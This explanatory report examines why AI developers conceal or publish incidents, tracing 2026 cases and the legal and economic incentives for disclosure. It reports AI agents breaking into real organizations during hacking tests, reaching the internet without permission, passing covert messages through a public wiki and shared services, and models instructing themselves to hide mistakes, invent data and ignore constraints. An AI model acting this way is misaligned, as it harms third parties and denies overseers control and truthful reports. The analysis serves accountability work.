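# Why AI developers conceal or publicize incidents and alarming internal findings

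## What developers know, whom they could tell, and who decides

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models before releasing them. Some tests go wrong, and others give results that worry the people running them. Often only the developer knows what happened, and it decides whom to tell, within limits that lawmakers have only begun to set. Developers have published some of this bad news within days, shared some only with a supplier or an outside evaluator, and presumably told no one outside the company about the rest.

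Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced such a choice on Friday, July 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the circumstances. The company had given an unreleased research model a hacking exercise against a fictional target, on a network that everyone involved believed was closed but that was mistakenly open to the internet. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, got into a real company's application, and stopped only after it found evidence that the company was real. Staff discovered this while reviewing 141,006 test runs, and also found break-ins at two more organizations by other Claude models. The earliest break-in dated from April.

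Nothing suggests that any outsider had connected Anthropic with the intrusions. It could have closed the connection and told no one. Instead it began notifying the three victims on Monday and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. On Thursday it published an account that named none of the three. It had looked for intrusions because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed on July 21 a break-in by its own models.

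### Incidents, near misses and alarming findings

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. The Anthropic break-ins meet both criteria. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard".

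A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) planted a doctored file in a store where OpenAI's test systems get trusted software. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had run the file, according to its technical report on that summer's events.

An alarming finding is a test or research result that suggests a serious risk before anything has gone wrong. A clear example would be a test showing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, with no real network attacked. A less clear-cut example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites the Institute's report that a model under evaluation tried to breach the Institute's own test infrastructure to find the answers to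 an impossible task.

These categories overlap. OpenAI's doctored file was a near miss if incidents are defined by harm, but an incident if they are defined by crossed limits. A company that has to label an event therefore has some room to choose the milder term or avoid these terms altogether. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes companies keeping "incident analogues" such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as an incident file without mentioning harm. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared record, but after eight years they mostly have not.

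Many of the hardest cases involve an internally deployed model, one that a developer uses or tests in-house but has not released to the public. The model that did most of the damage in OpenAI's case was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Such models can be more dangerous than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that developers often use versions built to comply with any request, and may let internal systems change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that build them. Fewer people can disclose an internal model's misbehavior, because the only witnesses are employees, contractors and any victim who notices, whereas any user of a public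 chatbot can post a screenshot.

### The possible audiences

A company can disclose an incident or finding to some audiences and not others.

Executives and the board also need to be told about problems, because someone further down usually sees the evidence first. The staff on shift may therefore be the first to decide who hears of a problem. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had been passing messages to one another through a shared software service. OpenAI later wrote that in early July the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, came days later.

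Outside the company, the injured party needs the news most urgently, so that it can change its passwords and find out what the intruder took. It can also sue. Competitors can check their own systems for the same fault, or tell customers about it. A regulator can demand changes or impose a fine, and some laws now require developers to report the most serious events. A security agency can help trace an intrusion, and may prefer that nobody else learn the details. Publication is the hardest choice to reverse because it informs all of these parties at once, along with investors, journalists and anyone who would like to copy the attack.

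Both companies used these distinctions in July 2026. On July 6, OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the shared software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. It told the public about the break-in fifteen days later. Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor that had helped run its tests, on the same day it notified the victims. It was also discussing with METR, an independent evaluator, a review that would include all the transcripts, but it promised the public only one, lightly redacted.

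Researchers who design disclosure rules make the same separation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort the relevant information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each. They intend the scheme for both public documents and private reports to regulators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports and whether the person reporting stays anonymous.

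The developer does not always decide alone whether to disclose an incident. Porcaro cites Reuters reporting that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

### Four ways of not telling

Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence why it said nothing. The reason matters for judging the company and for working out which rule would have changed its behavior.

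A company conceals an incident or finding when it knows about it and has decided not to tell some audience that is entitled to the news or has a strong interest in it. It delays when it intends to tell that audience but has not yet done so. A delay with no end date is hard to tell from concealment. Three days, two of them a weekend, passed between Anthropic's discovery and its first notices to victims. That may be a reasonable time for checking facts, or it may be long for a firm whose servers still hold what an intruder left behind, depending on what that firm could have done in those three days.

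Partial disclosure means reporting only part of what happened. Anthropic withheld the victims' names and most of the transcripts, and said it did so to protect those organizations. Leaving out details can also benefit the company if they show it was at fault. Selective disclosure is the broader practice of publishing some incidents or findings while withholding others. It is harder to spot because each published account may be complete and accurate.

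A company may also never investigate. Anthropic's earliest break-ins were in its records for about three months before anyone searched for them. Nobody has shown that the delay was deliberate, and the company says neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection. But a developer that does not search its records can truthfully say it knows of no incidents, so penalizing only the concealment of known incidents gives it a reason not to look.

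OpenAI's actions in July show how easily an outsider could confuse concealment with not knowing. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. By its account, it found evidence of its models' involvement only on July 20 and told Hugging Face that day. If that account is right, OpenAI did not yet know of the involvement on July 17 and so concealed nothing from Hugging Face that day. Its failure was in how it had interpreted the earlier alerts.

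### Liability, discovery and privilege

Lawyers have a large say in all of this, for reasons that take some explaining.

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, usually a duty to pay for it. Most liability claims come under tort law, and McGregor notes that nobody can win damages in tort without first establishing a harm. A company's own record of harms therefore helps anyone who wants to sue it. The threat became more concrete for technology firms in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other suits waiting on the result.

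Claimants must normally show fault as well, so what the company knew and when it knew it matter a great deal. Porcaro would rather put advanced AI under the old rule for ultrahazardous activities. Blasting is the textbook case, where whoever does the blasting pays for the damage, however careful they were. If courts applied that rule to AI, an internal memo about a known danger would probably matter less to the basic claim, since the claimant would not have to prove carelessness.

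Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California statute against knowingly accessing computers without permission, and on a provision in force since January 2026 that stops a defendant from pleading that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Because of the word "knowingly", the dispute includes what OpenAI knew beforehand,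 and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation that the company knew its agents were running amok. A plaintiff would want to find a record of a June alert and of the advice not to stop the run.

Plaintiffs can obtain a developer's internal records through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side of an American lawsuit can make the other hand over evidence. The federal rule, printed in University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers anything relevant to either side's case, including chat logs and draft reports, as long as the demand is proportionate and the material is not privileged. McGregor sees a perverse incentive in this. The candid account of causes that would help engineers most is also the one plaintiffs' lawyers would most like to read, so the companies best able to write it are reluctant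 to do so.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers. The Court held that the privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so an engineer can be made to testify about what she saw during a runaway test, though not to reveal what she wrote to company counsel about it. A related doctrine, work-product immunity, protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect.

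Companies therefore like to run investigations through their lawyers, but this does not always keep the findings from plaintiffs. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the case of Capital One, a bank that lost the data of 100 million customers in 2019. The bank hired a law firm the day after discovering the breach, and the security company Mandiant investigated at the lawyers' direction. A court still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without a lawsuit.

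A developer writing up an incident can't be sure in advance who will read it, as OpenAI learned in a copyright case about its deletion of data from LibGen, a pirate library. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes a ruling that most of one set of withheld Slack messages contained no request for legal advice. A lawyer's only contribution had been to rename the channel. In November 2025 the same magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) summarizes her reasoning as being that a company cannot put its good faith at issue and then use privilege to block questions about its state of mind. Bloomberg Government's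 *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that the district judge said in January that privilege may protect those messages after all.

Because of that uncertainty, law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report, according to a study by Schwarcz and colleagues based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers also routinely refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, because they fear that sharing a document with one outsider will forfeit its protection against others. This makes it harder for a company to share written findings with one audience but not another. The study concerns ordinary data breaches, but AI developers use the same firms and methods. OpenAI, for example, describes CrowdStrike, a security company, as among the experts "retained to assist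 counsel" in its investigation. That arrangement did not prevent a long public report, but the interviews suggest that engineers learn less once lawyers are in charge, which is in tension with McGregor's advice that in-house counsel should turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities.

### Where the disagreement lies

People hold roughly five views of a developer's choice between concealing and publicizing bad news, and a single company may act on several at once. The first is that silence benefits the company, because outsiders seldom find out and publication gives plaintiffs, regulators and rivals information to use against it. The second is that publishing benefits the company, because it earns trust and avoids the cover-up penalty, the extra harm a company suffers when an incident it hid is exposed. The third is that companies use both warnings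 and silence to try to get the regulation they want. The fourth is that the audience that matters is other developers, who could learn from each other's failures in confidence. The fifth, common in security agencies, is that some findings should be state secrets because publishing them would help attackers or foreign rivals.

The case for silence depends on how often hidden incidents come out anyway, and the case for publishing depends on whether customers, investors and courts really treat a company that confessed better than one that got caught. The claim that developers disclose for political advantage needs evidence that disclosures move legislation in their favor, and that motive is hard to distinguish from sincere alarm. Confidential sharing helps only if developers tell their rivals about embarrassing cases and the rivals act on them. Publication can also prompt rivals to act, as when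 Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. The case for secrecy depends on whether the details would help attackers more than the people who have to repair the weakness. All of these views assume that someone with authority knows the bad news when the choice is made, which was apparently not so at OpenAI in early July 2026.

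## How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

Most of the AI break-ins that became public in the summer of 2026 resulted from two separate faults. A fault in OpenAI's own test systems let the company's models break into Hugging Face in July. The other was an unintended internet connection in hacking exercises run by Irregular, the testing contractor, which let models from four developers enter real companies' systems in the spring. The two sets of incidents are easy to confuse because OpenAI's models were involved in both and the announcements overlapped, but the companies faced different choices. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the police before OpenAI had anything to decide, whereas the developers in Irregular's tests could have kept the incidents from the public, at least for a while.

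### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face published first, telling its users on Thursday, July 16, about an intruder that its staff had detected earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that a system of AI agents carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose model the intruder had used. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but did not mention that the attack might have come from a developer's own test.

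OpenAI worked out the answer to its customer's July 17 inquiry in steps. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found the link on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

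That exchange affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for its admission. By July 20 the victim had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, and the police had the case, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep the incident secret for long. But it went public the next day, when it could have kept the matter between the two companies for a few weeks while it investigated.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability, for which some safeguards were switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other was more capable and unreleased. The headline was about OpenAI and Hugging Face partnering to address a security incident, and the post included a friendly statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. OpenAI called its findings preliminary. At a press event on July 23, its president,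 Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the breach. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

More details came out gradually. On July 28 OpenAI clarified that the stronger model, which it had called "pre-release", was only a research prototype. It also disclosed that its models had used accounts at four other services during the breach, and a few more accounts in other tests. It did not name the four services. The next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked a second incident, involving the cloud company Modal, to a cybersecurity testing benchmark. OpenAI's technical report in August described Modal's part but still referred to another of the services only as "Organization 1".

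The full account appeared on August 26, thirty-six days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the technical report and gives a timeline that starts on May 12, ten weeks before OpenAI spoke publicly. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation the same day.

OpenAI's quick July account left out details that it gave in August. In July it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August it added that an internal team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and it conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. By then it was also clear that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also disclosed that agents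 doing unrelated work had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it found no connection with the July break-in.

Some of this took weeks of forensic work to establish. The earlier alerts needed no such work because staff had dealt with them at the time, though the people who wrote the July 21 post may not have known about them. For five weeks, the public knew whose models had done it but not that the company had had warnings.

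### One fault at Irregular, four announcements

Anthropic's search of its test records seems to have prompted the other disclosures about Irregular's tests. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, and Google heard at the end of the month. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular later confirmed that the break-ins at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

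Anthropic says Irregular had not known about the open connection before. If so, the news spread from Hugging Face to OpenAI, then to Anthropic, to Irregular and to the remaining developers in about two weeks. OpenAI would then have learned what its models had done in Irregular's tests partly because it had publicized what they did to Hugging Face.

The four developers therefore learned of their own cases within about a week of one another, months after the break-ins. Constantin dates the break-ins to May, although Anthropic's earliest was in April. The developers' responses differed considerably.

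Anthropic published on July 30, six days after its own discovery. OpenAI (2026) published on August 4, six days after it heard from Irregular. The exercise's fictional target had a name that happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. OpenAI said that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data and that the affected parties had already been notified.

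In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a separate matter it had learned of only the day before. The UK's AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test that began on July 25. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another developer, which OpenAI did not name. The Institute had noticed the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour. Because the Institute was publishing its own account, OpenAI had little to gain by delaying its disclosure.

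In August, Meta announced that its model had reached the internet during an Irregular test and breached an outside service. Meta blamed a testing misconfiguration. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) mentions the case and links to an earlier headline calling Meta the third AI giant in two weeks to make such an admission. That would put the announcement in the first half of the month.

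Google made no public statement until September 18, about seven weeks after it heard from Irregular. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that Gemini, Google's AI model, had entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed it but did not name the companies or the version of Gemini involved. OpenAI had mentioned on August 4 that Irregular had reported related incidents at other developers, which suggested that there were more cases than had been announced. For more than a month after that, the developers' own announcements still covered only three cases.

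The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's view that the hacks did not require public disclosure. Google's statements, as reported by TechSpot, suggest why. The company said that Gemini had stopped in each case once it identified the target as real, that no damage had resulted, that the affected organizations had been told, and that the testing procedures had since changed.

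Google's position has some merit, because the people who most needed to know about the fault already did. By early August it was public knowledge, and Irregular had told OpenAI that it was no longer active, so a fourth announcement would not have protected any servers. But Google based its decision on harm, while Anthropic and OpenAI published cases that they could have dismissed on similar grounds. Google's silence also distorted the public's understanding of the incidents. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would reveal something about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment would be a problem of managing a supplier. Outsiders could not fully tell which had happened while one of the four developers was silent. They also could not check Google's judgment that nothing serious had happened, because they did not know Google had made one.

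These cases are not enough to rank the four companies by candor, even though the fault was the same and the dates are close. Anthropic found its own cases, while OpenAI and Google learned of theirs from a supplier. OpenAI was already answering reporters' questions about Hugging Face, and a second break-in discovered by someone else at that moment would have looked terrible. Google had no such story to manage, and by the time it had checked the facts, three rivals had disclosed the same fault, so its own disclosure would have added less. The companies also differ in size, in legal exposure and in how much of their reputation rests on safety. Meta's case involved one outside service, while Google's involved three companies. Each company made the decision only once, and any of these differences could account for some of the gap between six days and seven weeks.

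### The German wiki

In August, while OpenAI was publishing updates about Hugging Face and disclosing the Irregular case, it did not disclose something else its agents had done. This at least allows a comparison, within the same company, between what it disclosed and what it did not.

Reuters revealed on September 4 that AI agents had been using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. A group of researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there while searching the web in late August for signs of unauthorized agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of edits at roughly 17,000, on a site that had received about 20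 in the previous ten years.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face fallout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also describes weeks of silence. A spokesperson replied that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so did not belong in the report on that incident, that the company had acted in good faith, and that its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki incident and promised rules for reporting such behavior in future.

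OpenAI said the two events were of different kinds. The Hugging Face breach had damaged another company's security, and security teams have an established routine for that. The wiki episode had looked to OpenAI more like a research finding about misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing things their developers did not want. OpenAI argued that nobody had a clear standard for reporting such findings. The Next Web accepts the distinction but points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

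Another difference is that somebody outside OpenAI already knew about the cases it published promptly, which were the Hugging Face breach, the Irregular break-in and the events in the UK test. The wiki was not published promptly, and as far as OpenAI could tell in August, nobody else knew about it. OpenAI may disclose incidents when it is unlikely to be able to keep them secret, or it may have had a procedure for security breaches and none for odd behavior in training. One withheld case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

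Other sites were affected too. On September 9 the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman wrote that every investigator they had spoken to put the number of affected sites above ten. The sites included a wiki for chemistry students that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish technology workers, and link-shortening services at two universities. None of the obscure sites' owners whom Reuters contacted replied, so site owners could not be relied on to raise the alarm.

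### Six more cases and a reporting framework

OpenAI published the rules and six new cases on September 16, eleven days after its promise. Constantin (2026) notes in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs, where outsiders would normally have been unlikely to notice anything.

Some cases concerned honesty. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. An unreleased model from the Astra family, OpenAI's next generation, wrote instructions to disregard its constraints into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model, asked about company earnings, used an access key that someone had accidentally left public, and made up the figures when it still could not find them. In the remaining cases, models put files on public hosting services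 without permission or left each other messages in OpenAI's internal software store. The August report had already described that kind of messaging.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that models had uploaded material to public file-hosting services on two occasions, in October and January. The October upload was about eleven months old when the public heard of it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behavior "observed in the last six months". Both can be true if staff discovered the October upload only in the spring or later, for instance while reviewing old training records. In that case, OpenAI knew about the upload for at most six months before disclosing it.

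Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no deadline for them. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. It may also withhold details because of security concerns, legal obligations or the need to let someone fix a flaw first. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

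Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI said it wanted people outside AI developers to be able to examine the evidence before deciding how AI development should proceed. The disclosures also supported a policy argument OpenAI made in the same post, that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

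The rules commit OpenAI to more than it had promised before, and they favor publishing when a case's significance is unclear. But they would have constrained OpenAI least in the cases that caused the trouble. The wiki and Hugging Face's servers belonged to third parties, and complex third-party cases go on a track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI published the Irregular case four business days after hearing of it, faster than the new timetable requires, before it had any framework. Appeals go to senior leaders, who by Reuters' account were the people keeping quiet about the wiki, so an employee who disagreed would have been asking them to reconsider their own decision. The framework's value will depend mostly on which cases go on the track without a fixed deadline and how often OpenAI uses the exceptions.

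### Government and United Nations websites

Nine days later, on September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had also used Census Bureau data. Bloomberg carried the story the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites* (2026). OpenAI said the information was publicly available and that it had found no use of the regulator's credentials and no sign of a compromise.

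That Friday, Transluce, an independent lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. It had come across data on the open web with new details about agents' visits to government sites, and had taken the details to OpenAI.

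The credit for this disclosure is mixed. OpenAI attributed its findings to a review it was already conducting, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as extensive and ongoing. But Transluce had also brought OpenAI evidence, and it published its own report on the day of the disclosure. It is unclear how long OpenAI had known about the visits.

Outsiders made the United Nations case public. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported on September 27 that The Wall Street Journal had described an independent research report on OpenAI agents entering a UN website, and compared the episode with events on US and Australian government sites. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) gives the alleged number of scans over three months. A scan looks for ways into a system and may not find one, so the figure measures persistence more than damage. Altman said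 on September 25 that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

### The delays compared

The delays below are counted from when a company learned of an event, and in most cases the company is the only source for that date. They leave out the time before anyone knew, which was often longer, as it was for Anthropic's earliest break-in. The table contains only events that became public. It can't show what share of incidents developers disclose, because nobody outside the companies knows how many there were.

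| Event | Company's knowledge | Public disclosure | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach: the victim | Hugging Face, week of July 13 | July 16 | Three days at most | Its own detection of the intruder |
| Hugging Face breach: the source | OpenAI, July 20 | July 21; full report August 26 | One day; 37 days for the full report | An internal alert, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence |
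| Irregular tests: three organizations | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30 | Six days | Its own search, after OpenAI's July 21 announcement |
| Irregular tests: one website | OpenAI, July 29 | August 4 | Six days | Notice from Irregular |
| UK AI Security Institute test | OpenAI, August 3 | August 4 | One day | Notice from the Institute, which was also publishing |
| Irregular tests: one outside service | Meta, late July | August | Probably about two weeks at most | Notice from Irregular, with rivals already publishing |
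| Irregular tests: three companies | Google, end of July | September 18 | About seven weeks | Reporting by The Wall Street Journal |
| German wiki | OpenAI, some weeks before September 4 | September 4; OpenAI's acknowledgment September 5 | Weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Six further OpenAI cases | OpenAI, dates unclear; earliest event in October 2025 | September 16 | Up to eleven months after the event | OpenAI's promise after the wiki reports |
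| US government websites | OpenAI, date unclear | September 25 | Unknown | OpenAI's review and Transluce's investigation |
| UN data hub | Unknown | By September 27 | Unknown | Independent research, reported by The Wall Street Journal |

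## The case that silence pays

In most of the cases that became public in 2026, somebody outside the company knew about the event before the company announced it. Developers that kept bad news to themselves whenever they could would produce the same pattern. There is a good argument that a purely self-interested developer would do this even without malice, because the company that discloses bears the harm while most of the benefit goes to others.

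### What a company gives up by speaking

Plaintiffs can get a date, a cause and often an admission from a published incident report, and they can use it to work out which internal documents to request in discovery. Safety research can also help their case. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that work proving a company knew of a danger may make a court more likely to find it negligent. Participants at a workshop summarized in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised liability as a basic obstacle to disclosure and suggested safe harbors, rules that shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports a problem.

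Customers and investors may also react badly to disclosure. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, discusses Anthropic's earlier announcement that attackers had used Claude in a large hacking campaign. It argues that a company that admits such things risks its valuation and reputation and invites regulators' scrutiny, while silent competitors go unpunished. A customer comparing two suppliers sees a break-in at one and none at the other, but the second may simply not have disclosed its break-ins.

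Competitors, meanwhile, benefit from another developer's investigation without facing the same public scrutiny. Google apparently learned of the fault in Irregular's tests because of Anthropic's search, and it kept quiet in public while Anthropic and OpenAI faced questions.

A competitor can also learn from a warning that it is falling behind. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. Publishing the evidence lets defenders protect themselves. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so rivals who read the warning also learn that the laboratory may be ahead, and they may start their next training runs sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories most, because they have a lead to lose, so they withhold their findings more often than others do.

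As a made-up example, suppose that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory it faces is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, this costs an advanced laboratory $200 million and any other laboratory $100 million. Publishing a warning is worth $100 million to the laboratory, and preparing it costs between nothing and $500 million, with every amount equally likely. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival then speeds up after a quarter of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 10% of their findings and the others publish 15%, so exactly half of published warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and waiting. If a subsidy doubled the value of publishing, laboratories would issue twice as many warnings, but the rival would speed up after half of them.

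Developers react quickly to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is less clear that safety warnings have this effect. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, it also published benchmark results, so competitors could see its progress directly. Ding concedes that no one can tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its release plans in response. The effect is also likely to be weaker for embarrassing incidents, such as agents filling up an old wiki, than for alarming findings about what a model can do, because such incidents reveal less about who is ahead.

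### A simple model of the choice

Four quantities are enough to describe the decision. Disclosing an incident costs the company D, in legal claims, lost customers and so on, and brings it a benefit B, such as trust. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability p that it comes out anyway, through a victim, an employee or an outside researcher. The company then pays D plus the cover-up penalty, P. Disclosure has a net cost of D − B and hiding has an expected cost of p(D + P), so a company that cares only about money discloses when

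p(D + P) > D − B.

Suppose disclosure costs a company $200 million (D) and brings no benefit, while being caught hiding the problem adds a penalty of $300 million (P). Hiding then costs $500 million if it fails, so the company discloses only if it puts the chance of exposure above 200/500, or 40%. At a 20% chance, hiding costs $100 million on average, half as much as disclosure. If disclosure brings a benefit of $80 million, its net cost drops to $120 million and the threshold falls to 120/500, or 24%.

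The figures are only illustrations, but the formula shows what might change a developer's mind. With no benefit from disclosure, doubling the cover-up penalty to $600 million lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%. If the truth would instead take years to emerge, and executives count a dollar lost then as 80 cents today, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%. The company also has to guess p in advance, and it may guess badly.

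The inequality leaves out any benefit to others. Suppose a warning would save other companies $1 billion by letting them fix the same flaw. If the developer gains nothing from disclosing and has a 30% chance of being exposed, it loses $150 million on average by hiding and $200 million by disclosing. It therefore stays silent, and the other companies lose the $1 billion. This is roughly what the Takshashila Institution means by a market failure.

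The model treats each incident separately, so it probably understates how much disclosing one can hurt a developer. A disclosure leads reporters and lawmakers to ask about other incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. According to Nolan's September report, Ryan said the company refused to answer.

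### Why outsiders don't simply assume the worst

The calculation so far ignores what people infer from silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that this inference could force full disclosure. Suppose that sellers have products worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows its product's value and can prove it for free, and buyers know this. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50, so sellers with products worth more than 50 would prove it. Buyers would then infer that the remaining products were worth no more than 50 and pay only 25 for them. Sellers with products worth more than 25 would then disclose, lowering the price of the rest to 12.5, and so on until only a seller with a worthless product had nothing to gain by disclosing.

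If what economists call unraveling happened with AI incidents, customers would assume that a developer with no published incidents had terrible ones. Developers with bad but not terrible records would then publish them quickly to avoid that assumption.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. He argued that outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a silent firm with bad news can pass as one with nothing to report.

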